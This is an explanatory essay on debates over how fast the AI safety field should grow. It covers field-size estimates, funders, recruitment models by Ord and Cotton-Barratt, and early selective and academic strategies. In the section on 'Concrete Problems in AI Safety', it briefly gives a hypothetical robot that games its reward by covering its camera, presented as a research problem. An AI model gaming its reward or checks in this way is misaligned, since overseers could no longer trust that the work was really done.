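# How fast should AI safety grow? Changing views in the field, 2014 to 2026

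## What growing the AI safety field means and how large it has become

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations that do this work. Technical researchers study how AI systems reach their answers, test new systems for dangerous abilities, and look for training methods that make systems behave as their makers intend. Policy and governance staff work in think tanks, campaign groups and government agencies. Others run the field's offices, courses, events and grants.

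According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Throughout that period, and for some years before it, people in AI safety argued about how fast the field should grow. Their argument can be hard to follow, partly because they meant different things by "growth" and partly because estimates of the field's size differ by a factor of two or more.

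### Field-building and four kinds of growth

Field-building means bringing people into the field, training them or supporting them. Funders also call it capacity-building. The research and policy work it is supposed to increase is called direct work. Examples of field-building in the 80,000 Hours guide include fellowships, university groups, shared offices, career advice, videos for the general public, and grantmaking. *Building the field of AI safety*, a topic page on the EA Forum discussion site, defines the term more broadly, to cover "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community". Under this definition, field-building can change who is in the field without making it larger.

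The usual case for field-building is a multiplier argument. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal argues that someone who persuades one equally talented friend to spend a career on direct work has almost doubled their own lifetime contribution in a little time. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the field's largest funder. 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to BlueDot Impact, a seven-person organisation that runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for roughly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the estimate is proportional to it.

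People who call for the field to grow, or to stop growing so fast, may have any of these in mind:

- more researchers, meaning people who work on safety full-time;
- more organisations to employ them and to try different approaches;
- more public supporters, who may sign letters, join protests or write to politicians without ever working in the field;
- more mainstream scientists who take up safety topics from existing posts in universities and companies.

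Someone can want one of these and oppose another. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 and only around 300 people for other roles. Someone who thinks the field is short of founders and managers could therefore want more organisations but no more research fellows. One commenter on Bergal's post called most current alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) useless, but still supported recruiting because they thought most of the benefit came from helping people understand what was at stake. They also counted it as a plus that few recruits would end up working at AI companies. 80,000 Hours reports that some critics think the field has done harm by advertising AI's economic potential or by associating safety with liberal politics. A person who believes the second of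 these might fund a technical laboratory and oppose a public campaign. Bergal recommends judging each kind of field-building separately, and thinks even a broad sceptic should be able to find some worth backing.

### How large the field is

80,000 Hours relies on estimates by Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who writes about AI safety. In 2022 he estimated that the field had about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time workers as one. A few months later, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours also estimated a total of 400, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000, in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023). *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, September 2025) put the field at about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 in all.

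He listed organisations and estimated the number of people at each by looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then making what he called an intuitive guess. The 2025 technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 full-time equivalents. The largest is the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40, the evaluation group METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research with 30 each. By his dates, more than three quarters of the technical organisations started in 2021 or later. The non-technical list covers policy, forecasting and advocacy groups, the largest being the European AI Office, also with 50.

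This kind of count misses most academics who work on safety outside a recognised safety group, as well as company staff who spend only part of their time on safety. For the big AI companies, McAleese included only teams devoted full-time to safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). When readers told him his figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked low, he agreed that they might be underestimates. The count is also too high in places, because a few of the listed institutes also work on AI ethics and other subjects far from catastrophic risk. It includes the few dozen staff of groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI, but no public supporters.

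The two estimates are three years apart. The figure for technical staff doubled in that time, from 300 to 600, which implies growth of about 26% a year (the cube root of 600/300 is about 1.26). The 2025 post has lower rates, which McAleese obtained by fitting curves to the whole period from 2010 to 2025. A third calculation uses only the 2025 lists and compares the organisations that existed in 2022 with those active in 2025.

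| | 2022 estimate | 2025 estimate | Yearly growth between the estimates | Yearly growth fitted to 2010–2025 | Yearly growth 2022–2025 within the 2025 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% | 16% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% | 18% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | not fitted | 17% |

The fitted rates are lower partly because they include the slow decade before 2020. McAleese also gave every organisation its 2025 headcount for each year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety staff in 2010, the year it began. This makes the early field look too big and its growth look too slow. One reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research, and McAleese conceded that his figure for that year, about 50, was too high. For the non-technical field he fitted a straight line, which adds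 the same number of people every year. The percentage growth rate therefore changes from year to year, and the 30% can only be a rough average.

Part of the jump from 100 to 500 non-technical staff probably comes from counting more organisations. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 non-technical FTEs in the 2025 list, nearly three times what McAleese counted in 2022, and for 386 technical FTEs, against 300 in the earlier count. Some of the difference must be later hiring, but McAleese told a reader that the new count also included more organisations. Comparing the two estimates therefore probably overstates growth, while the calculation within the 2025 lists understates it because it assumes the older organisations did no hiring. The true rate for the whole field over those three years most likely lies between 17% and 40%.

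The field doubles in about four and a half years at 17% annual growth, and in about two at 40%. Another reader of the 2025 post, using a separate dataset, estimated that capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful) was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If that is right, safety research was either roughly keeping pace or falling well behind, and it is unclear from McAleese's data which.

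Only rougher estimates exist for 2026, and McAleese had not posted a recount by June. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* treats 1,100 as a likely undercount, because it includes only organisations that call their work AI safety, and estimates "a few thousand people" instead. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people worked on misalignment alone, the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. He said 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates, which remained unpublished. BlueDot's nearly 1,000 employed alumni would make up about nine tenths of a field of 1,100, which is hard to believe, so either the field is much larger or BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese would not.

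Counts of safety staff inside the AI companies depend just as much on definitions. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated their number. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts it at about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 25 across his two lists six months earlier. Hiring alone could hardly explain such a large gap, and Mentat notes that the column's figure isn't based on a clear definition of safety work.

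### Who sets the pace

The speed of growth depends largely on decisions by a fairly small number of people, most obviously funders. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Its capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal says the team has 11 people, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking staff.

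Funding is sometimes limited by staff rather than money. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers routinely say that they could give more if they had more people to investigate proposals. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director, told prospective applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. So when a funder hires cautiously, it slows the organisations that depend on its grants. Coefficient also faces the field's dilemma about growth within its own organisation. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it aims to expand its funding significantly again while keeping its ability to make big decisions quickly.

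Training programmes make a similar choice when they decide how many people to admit. MATS, the programme that comes up most often in these arguments, has experienced researchers mentor newcomers. Stanford students started it as a part-time project in 2021. It has also led to new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing group Apollo Research after taking part, told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

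80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but that only a small fraction have what the employer wants and organisations may struggle to fill a post. One round of a policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, attracted thousands of applications, while an opening for someone to help run the fellowship drew only a few qualified candidates. Employers could fill more posts by lowering their standards or training people on the job, but whether they should is one of the main points in dispute.

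All this assumes that deliberate recruiting changes what people do. The best evidence is a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked, without prompting, for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one field-building programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy funded. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. Bergal cautions that some respondents came through those same programmes, that they knew who was asking, and that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. The survey also cannot show how many of these people would have entered the field anyway.

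Some of the field's growth has had little to do with deliberate recruiting. 80,000 Hours credits part of it to the surge of interest in AI after the arrival of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments have also contributed substantially. In McAleese's lists, 135 of the 438 FTEs at organisations founded after 2022 work for three public bodies: the AI Security Institute in Britain, the European AI Office, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Donations from AI companies' employees may soon have a comparable effect. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies have gone public, and even a small share of that would multiply the field's budget.

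### Where the debate took place, and its main positions

Most of the argument happened in public on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI, where McAleese and Bergal both posted. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement overlaps with the AI safety field. Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more of the people doing useful safety work had come in through effective altruism, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. Much of the record is in long comment threads under the posts, where funders, researchers and programme directors answer one another.

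From 2014 to about 2020, the prevailing view was that the field should stay small and choose its members carefully. During the funding boom of 2021 and 2022, many people argued for rapid expansion, while others objected, fearing that the quality of the work would suffer. After 2023, when AI had become a common topic of conversation, attention turned to mainstream scientists and the public. By 2025 and 2026, a growing number of people thought the field had grown too slowly, including some at the funders and training programmes that set its pace.

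## Early models of when to recruit and how publicly, 2014 to 2017

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asked when a small group facing a distant danger should recruit and when it should do research. In *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how much a new recruit is worth and how much public attention a young movement should seek. Both worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote for effective altruists in general as well as for people in AI safety. They agreed that growth was among the most valuable things a young movement could work on, but also gave reasons not to grow as fast as possible, so both sides in later arguments could draw on their work.

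Ord and Cotton-Barratt were refining a simpler idea from *The haste consideration*, a 2012 post on the 80,000 Hours blog. In it, Matt Wage argued that resources for improving the world, including recruits, are vastly more valuable if they arrive sooner. In the crudest version of the argument, it takes two years to turn someone into a committed altruist, so starting two years earlier doubles the number of altruists in the long run. Reducing Suffering's *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* objects that movements run out of people to recruit, so an early start adds a few years to the movement's existence or modestly increases its size.

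### Ord's case for growing first

Ord, a philosopher, published his essay on existential risks in July 2014. These are risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He gave five reasons for thinking that the value of work on them depends heavily on when people do it.

The first, nearsightedness, favours waiting. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help. Ord imagined a person who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She may learn that AI was not the main danger, that she had chosen the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew.

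The other four favour starting early. Course setting means working out whether a movement is heading in the right direction and redirecting it if it isn't, and doing this sooner saves more. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do. A university degree is more useful at the start of a career than near the end, and an organisation that becomes more efficient, or less likely to collapse, benefits for as long as it exists.

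Work spent growing the field can produce more work later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, but recruiting can expand a field by double-digit percentages a year until the people who are easiest to reach have joined. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. At 21% a year, the growth rate McAleese fitted for the technical field, one hour would become fewer than seven after a decade and a hundred after about 24 years.

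Serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another. Builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, and if research works the same way, hiring more people later won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this consideration. Examples from business suggested a lead of a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how the benefit compared with the effort wasted by working on the wrong problem.

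Money, political influence and supporters can go to whatever turns out to matter, so nearsightedness hardly reduces their value. He therefore thought the next decade should focus on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and later decades on research into specific risks, with enough time left for steps that must be done in sequence. Career advice would shift from building the movement to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work.

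Ord thought it "quite plausible" that research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction might produce ten times as much value. He guessed both figures rather than calculating them.

Both depend on having plenty of time. Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, a figure he took from a survey by colleagues at his institute, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among all respondents and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers. Only 170 of 549 people answered, including 29 of the 100 most-cited, and the largest group of respondents came from conferences that the institute had hosted. The median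 dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were 2022 and 2075, so a plan built around the middle of the range could fail badly if AI came early. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, but he still favoured some movement building.

Ord did not recommend growing as fast as possible, even with decades to spare. He warned that rapid growth could add noise to a movement, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse. On his account, a collapse would be especially damaging because early recruiting is worth so much only if the movement survives long enough for the growth to compound. He did not estimate how likely these harms were, or how fast a movement would have to grow before they outweighed the gains.

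### Research that could not wait

Ord wanted some research early because it might show whether a risk was credible, attract academics, or hold together a movement that would otherwise be too abstract to last. He valued this research mainly as a means to growth and better direction.

One reader who replied to Ord's essay on the EA Forum argued that people who do interesting research attract others who are interested in it, while people who only talk about doing research "attract people who like to talk about research". The same reader thought concrete work taught lessons that planning could not, and pointed out that a movement might disband before it reached its research phase. Another reader asked whether 25 to 35 years was such a long time.

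Cotton-Barratt raised the objection that moved Ord most. If AI arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on making it safe, and each person's work will have mattered more. Ord added a postscript calling this "a major additional reason in favour of early object-level work", meaning research on the risk itself. Cotton-Barratt developed the argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with one aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He assumed that the chance of solving either problem rises with the logarithm of the total work on it, so an extra unit is worth half as much when the total is twice as large.

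In his first model, work done today does not affect how much other people do later. The value of work on early AI relative to late AI is the product of three ratios, which he asked colleagues to guess. The median guesses were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come early as late, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant if AI came early, and that the problem would receive ten times as much work in total if AI came late. Their product is 3.3, so work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI.

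The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that the total grows exponentially. The value of a new unit of work then depends on how much it adds in proportion to the work already done. The median guess was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Since 0.22 times 3 is 0.66, work on the late problem came out about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

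The comparison depends on guesses that varied widely. In the first model, the lowest guesses for all three ratios give 0.12 and the highest give 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that using a different person's estimates might reverse the conclusion. He took the models as weak support for paying more attention to early AI. He was more confident that work on late AI was useful mainly for attracting attention and more work, and that people should choose it largely for that purpose. He and Ord largely agreed about late AI.

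### Awareness, inclination and where a movement ends up

Ord said little about how to recruit. In May 2015 Cotton-Barratt offered a model that places every person on two scales. Awareness is how much someone knows about a movement, and inclination is how favourably they regard it, or would if they knew more. People high on both scales join and spread the word, while those who know a lot about the movement and dislike it oppose it. Almost everyone starts out knowing nothing about the movement, and their opinion may shift a little as they learn more, partly under the influence of the supporters and opponents around them.

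Cotton-Barratt used "publicity" to mean raising awareness of a movement across the population, for example through a stunt that newspapers report widely. Advocacy reaches fewer people and tries to improve their opinion of the movement, for example through a persuasive newspaper article. The better choice depends on where the movement will end up once most people know about it, and he described four possible outcomes.

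| End state | What happens | Cotton-Barratt's example | What recruiters can mainly affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The movement is big enough to do all the useful work | Fundraising for a specific project | How soon it reaches full size |
| Collapse | People turn against the movement or lose interest | Marxism | Whether it survives |
| Controversy | Almost everyone knows about it, but many do not support it | Abortion | How large it finally becomes |
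| Acceptance | Supporting it becomes normal | Ending the use of lead in consumer products | How soon it reaches full size |

In the saturation and acceptance scenarios, the movement's final size is fixed, so the sensible aim is to reach it quickly, and publicity usually does this better than advocacy. In the controversy scenario, the final size depends on what people think of the movement, so advocacy is probably the better investment. Cotton-Barratt thought effective altruism was most likely heading for controversy, and that movements linked to it, including the existential risk movement, would probably end in controversy or collapse. He advised them to avoid hostility, moralising and needless controversies, and to win over respected communicators early. This advice mattered most where success would depend on policy, because a small group without opponents may influence a government more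 easily than a large group with many.

### What one recruit is worth

His first worked example concerns a movement whose final size is fixed. It has 10,000 members, gains 10 a day and will level off at 100,000. Someone who brings in 10 extra people puts it one day ahead of schedule. From then on, the movement always has as many extra members as would have joined on the following day. Added up until growth stops, those extra members come to the 90,000 people who had yet to join, each present for one additional day. The general formula is:

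Benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time by which growth is brought forward

Here the benefit is 90,000 days of work, or about 250 years. Divided among the 10 recruits, that is about 25 years each.

Cotton-Barratt stressed that the value of a recruit depends heavily on the movement's final size. A recruit is worth about 2.5 years of work if the movement will stop at 20,000 people, and about 2,500 years if it will reach 10 million. The value also depends on the current growth rate. A movement that already gains 20 people a day gets half as much from each recruit as one that gains 10, because 10 extra people put it only half a day ahead. He also thought that counting new members would exaggerate the benefit, though probably by less than a factor of ten. Signing up people who were about to join anyway does not replenish the supply of nearly persuaded people. His calculation also counts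 work done decades later as equal in value to work done now, which favours recruiting over direct work.

In the second example, the movement has the same size and growth rate but is heading for a million members, and public opinion can change that total. It could recruit 300 people by doing something controversial, which would permanently put off 1% of those who might ever join. That 1% is 100 people at the movement's current size but 10,000 at its full size. The 300 recruits put growth a month ahead, which by the formula is worth 990,000 months of work, or roughly 81,000 years. But the movement then levels off with 10,000 fewer members, losing 10,000 years of work every year. After about eight years at full size the loss overtakes the gain, and after 20 years it is more than twice as large.

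This result depends on people staying offended for decades. Elsewhere in the article, Cotton-Barratt estimated that changes of opinion would be worth a quarter as much if they faded over time and as they spread to new people. The same reduction here would bring the loss after 20 years to about 50,000 years of work, making the controversial option the better one. The example shows how a movement can lose by chasing quick gains, but not whether a particular campaign is worth running.

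He had another reason to think small differences in opinion could matter a great deal. If favourable opinion in a population of a billion followed a bell curve, and only people at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average joined, the movement would have about 72,000 members. Lowering the bar to 3.7 would add 35,000. Few people are enthusiastic enough to join a demanding movement, and many more fall just short.

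Cotton-Barratt thought that interest in existential risk was substantially limited because the field had few credible projects to show, whereas people recruiting for work on global poverty could point to programmes that demonstrably worked. He thought one of the best ways to attract people was to do research that clearly helped and explain why, even if other research would have had a bigger immediate effect. Ord had allowed for some early research for similar reasons, but Cotton-Barratt gave it a much larger role. If he was right, the field could not spend a decade mostly recruiting and leave the research for later.

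### Coordination costs and the ideal size

When Cotton-Barratt added a foreword in November 2017, he still agreed with the article but thought he had left out an important drawback of growth. Larger movements have to put more effort into communication and coordination. Extra effort within one area also brings diminishing returns, so a movement that doubles in size may be much less than twice as valuable. He gave no formula, but doubling a group from 10 people to 20 raises the number of possible working pairs from 45 to 190.

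People also differ in how much they can contribute to a given problem. He suggested that a community should ideally include as many of the people very well placed to help as possible, and few others, because a crowd makes it harder for the core members to work together. For some problems, that could mean quite a small community. He had overlooked this in 2015 partly because his main example was global poverty, where more supporters help even when the movement is already large.

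This changes how to read the first worked example, which assumes that the 90,000 people still to come are as useful as those already there. If a problem can make good use of only 20,000 people, a recruit is worth at most 2.5 years of work, even if 100,000 would be willing to join. Once the movement has 20,000 useful members, another average member adds nothing and may get in the way, but an unusually well-suited one is still worth having, so recruiters should spend their time finding the right people.

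Cotton-Barratt did not say how large the AI safety field should be, and people can reasonably disagree. Someone who thinks safety depends on a few hard theoretical ideas will probably want a small field, while someone who thinks it will take thousands of experiments, or laws that need public support, will want a much larger one.

### How far to trust the models

Neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt had much data. Cotton-Barratt said in replies to comments on *How valuable is movement growth?* that he had spent one to two weeks on the paper and wanted to give people better tools for thinking about the value of a recruit. Some readers worried that he was reinventing what sociologists already knew about social movements. He had looked at that research, though not deeply, and thought it dealt mostly with short-term effects, while he wanted to know how those led to long-term ones. Another reader had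 spent several days reading the sociology and found little of value.

He estimated that gaining one member for effective altruism was worth about $300,000 of direct work, and that noticeably improving one person's opinion of it was worth about $150,000. He admitted that the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head", but said he would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. A reader who commented on the paper would not have been surprised by a larger error. The reader also doubted that improving opinions mattered more than raising awareness, and that effective altruism would ever become very large. If both doubts are correct, the case for advocacy over publicity is much weaker, and so is the case for putting growth ahead of direct work.

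The preference for advocacy also assumes that a bad first impression does lasting damage. An early EA Forum post, *To grow, hit the brakes*, took this to an extreme, claiming that every exposure that fails to win someone over is a loss. The post argued that effective altruists should stop seeking attention until they had tested and improved their message. A commenter objected that it gave no evidence for the claim. Suppose half the population will always join and the other half never will. Those who turn down the first approach will also turn down the second, so the first may seem to have put them off even though a better message would have made no difference. Testing which explanation is right would take an experiment in which similar people hear different messages, and neither the post nor the comments offered one.

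Cotton-Barratt's model also assumes that a movement grows mainly because its members recruit others. He noted that recruiting early could matter much less in the long run if something external drives growth, such as the spread of a new technology. Language models have since driven some of AI safety's growth. That would make the 25 years in his first example too high, although recruiting could still affect who joined first and what newcomers found when they arrived.

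Ord and Cotton-Barratt worried about different effects of careless growth. Ord was mostly concerned that too many newcomers might blur a movement's ideas or change its values. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt was mostly concerned with opinion outside the movement. An organisation could quietly double its research staff and offend nobody, yet be unable to train them all. A public campaign could make enemies without adding any researchers. Someone who worries about one problem therefore has no particular reason to oppose the kind of growth that causes the other.

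Rob Wiblin's talk *Movement development*, given at the 2015 EA Global conference in San Francisco, set out the strongest arguments against growth, including the effort needed to bring new members up to speed. But Ord and Cotton-Barratt both recommended working on growth, and warned mostly about how to do it.

Max Dalton, who then ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote in a 2022 comment on Cotton-Barratt's paper that this line of thinking had influenced many community-building efforts, "mostly for better". The cautious part of the advice resembles what effective altruist groups did next. In *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth*, Peter Hurford of the research organisation Rethink Priorities describes their deliberate decisions to stop mass marketing and Facebook advertising, in the hope of bringing in fewer people of much higher average quality. Whether that was right was still an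 open question in January 2026, when the EA Forum republished Ord's essay with a poll asking whether the past decade should have seen more investment in growth at the expense of research.

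## The case for a small and selective field, 2014 to 2020

The effective altruist groups that gave up mass marketing wanted to protect a movement with many causes. People in AI safety were cautious because they needed help from AI researchers, some of whom thought the danger was imaginary, and because very few people yet knew how to do the work. Both groups came to prefer a few well-chosen recruits to a large following, but evidence that this was the right choice for one group does not always apply to the other.

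### Finding the few people who could help

In April 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, cut back its public outreach to focus on mathematics. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, had introduced thousands of people to its concerns. MIRI (2013) doubted that more outreach would add much, and said it could not match the prestige of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new centre at Cambridge. Neither reason implies that publicity did harm. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), it made few direct outreach efforts that year, mainly a new website, more use of social media and some talks for general audiences.

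MIRI's case for being selective was based on the difficulty of strategy research, such as work on how AI might develop and which interventions looked promising. MIRI wanted more of this research but believed that very few people had the knowledge and analytical ability to contribute. Newcomers also found it hard to catch up because little of the existing analysis had been written up clearly. Mathematical work was easier to share, since a mathematician could start on a well-stated problem without accepting any of MIRI's views about the future. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one draft within hours of it appearing online.

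MIRI was in no hurry to hire these mathematicians. It planned workshops of four to eight people, at about $5,000 each, to learn which arrangements produced progress. It still recruited through small workshops between 2018 and 2020.

Qualified people were scarce partly because there was little for them to read. Able outsiders couldn't contribute to a debate that took place mainly in private conversation. MIRI expected *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, to help. According to *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's summary of the book's last chapter, Bostrom recommended two main activities, strategic analysis and building capacity. By capacity he meant a capable base of supporters who took the future seriously and could respond to new information. His main example was a network of well-informed, discerning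 donors.

Bostrom also wanted to shape the field's culture as it grew. He cared especially whether its members could respond to what he called crucial considerations, ideas that might turn a desirable intervention into an undesirable one. This is a reason to care about how people join, because someone who joined because of a slogan may leave or resist correction when the slogan turns out to be wrong.

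According to Open Philanthropy's (2015) notes from a May 2015 conversation about funding, Bostrom suggested choosing capable people rather than promising projects, since smart people with a genuine interest in the problem could make a lot of progress. He also saw much value in exploring freely instead of following a fixed research agenda. In a later interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he said the subject now needed "some really bright researchers" and a sound direction for their work more than it needed further attention.

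Neither Bostrom nor MIRI offered data on how much more the best researchers achieved than good ones. Their view is most plausible when researchers are still working out what a field's problems are. Once researchers can divide a problem into well-defined tasks, more people can help, and MIRI's turn to mathematics was a step toward defining such tasks.

### How publicity might repel researchers

Some of the best-known people warning about AI in 2014 and 2015 did not build AI systems. Andrew Ng, who did and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had little patience with the warnings. In an interview that *Superintelligence 29* reproduces, he compared working on the problem to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and hoped that criticism from other prominent researchers would end "the hype about evil killer robots". Safety advocates badly needed people with his expertise,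 but he had encountered their subject mainly as hype.

The economist Robin Hanson thought that having many fans alongside a few experts could be bad for the field. Fans may enjoy the drama more than the detail. If they keep predicting disasters that don't happen, or say things that sound foolish, people become less willing to listen to experts on the same subject.

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, set out the danger in more detail in May 2016, when he announced that AI risk would be a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good". Efforts to draw attention to the risks could lead to crude media stories, as he believed they already had, and these could bring premature regulation. AI researchers who opposed such regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk, and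 the field would lose the people it most wanted to recruit.

He also feared that if a funder promoted a line of research without advice and support from leading AI researchers, people might take all risk-focused research less seriously. Avoiding this meant talking to those researchers first, which took time because they were busy.

A bad start might also be hard to correct. In a talk on avoiding accidental harm, Dalton and Vollmer used AI safety as an example of a subject where it matters who speaks first. An early speaker's reputation may attach to the idea, and later speakers may copy how that person talks about it. Even a well-meant and fairly competent speech can leave the field worse off if someone better would otherwise have gone first. In *New article* (2018), which announced an article on accidental harm, 80,000 Hours made the general point that the first people to work on a neglected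 problem have a "disproportionate influence on the field's reputation" and on who else enters it.

This argument works best when nobody has yet heard of the subject. By 2016 many people had, so it was too late for careful researchers to shape the public's first impression of AI safety by keeping quiet. Karnofsky partly accepted this. He thought the existing attention had already made premature regulation a real possibility, so he was interested in funding institutions that could explain publicly whether and when governments should intervene, even if their answer was "not for the foreseeable future". When a subject is already well known, caution about publicity can therefore be a reason for credible people to say more about it.

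### Growth through academic respectability, 2015 and 2016

While MIRI and Bostrom were looking for a few exceptional people, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, tried to interest the whole AI profession in safety. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico, where researchers from universities and AI companies met people who worried about long-term risks. The organisers kept journalists out. The institute also released an open letter that called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial but did not predict catastrophe. Thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers.

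Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research, and that July it announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects. A panel of experts chose the winners. Open Philanthropy contributed to the programme but, according to Karnofsky, would not have done so if its own nontechnical staff had been choosing. Many strong academics applied, which suggests that some researchers had stayed away because they lacked funding or professional encouragement, not interest.

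In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Most of them worked at Google or OpenAI, or at Stanford or Berkeley. They used the example of a cleaning robot to describe five problems that a machine learning researcher could start on straight away:

- finishing a job without causing damage along the way, such as knocking over a vase;
- earning its reward honestly, and not by covering its camera so that it sees no mess;
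- behaving well when people can check only some of its work;
- experimenting safely, so that it never tries a wet mop on an electrical socket;
- coping with surroundings that differ from those in its training.

They argued that researchers could usually discuss accidents without bringing in superintelligence. A sceptic like Ng could work on any of the five.

Karnofsky added a link to the paper that month, having already argued that concrete technical problems would help build a community of people able to work on later risks. He wanted leading AI researchers to "play leading roles" and saw little overlap between the staff of existing safety organisations and people with substantial experience in mainstream AI. If he was right, the field would have to bring in outsiders to get the skills it lacked, because choosing more carefully among people already interested would not be enough.

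Karnofsky also had some evidence that the outsiders were approachable. Open Philanthropy had asked 35 AI researchers for a conversation, making a particular effort to reach sceptics, and 25 had agreed. About three quarters of them were tenure-track academics or senior company researchers. Most had not thought much about the risks but seemed generally supportive, and Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. The sample probably overstates researchers' support, because a few well-known researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. Still, two years of excited newspaper coverage had evidently not turned the profession as a whole against the subject.

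The academic strategy was cautious about publicity but aimed to recruit many researchers. It relaxed one of Bostrom's requirements, that people in the field care about the problem for its own sake. A professor with no interest in preventing human extinction might take a grant for research on robust systems and move on when the money ran out. Supporters could reply that useful results don't depend on researchers' motives, and that some professors would come to care about the larger problem after working on a small part of it.

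### Muehlhauser's case studies

Karnofsky's plans for 2016 included looking for earlier cases in which donors had helped a technical field to grow. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy, did this work and published it as *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He chose cases mostly because they resembled AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and because good sources seemed to be available. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly. He gave quicker accounts of other fields, including cryonics, nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, environmentalism and animal advocacy, and warned that these were more likely to be mistaken.

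His main finding was that people had already tried most of the obvious ways to build a young field, and that these methods "often work". They include workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres for academic research, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for advocacy. He also found that fields differed enormously in who paid for them, how actively donors directed the work, and how much of the growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

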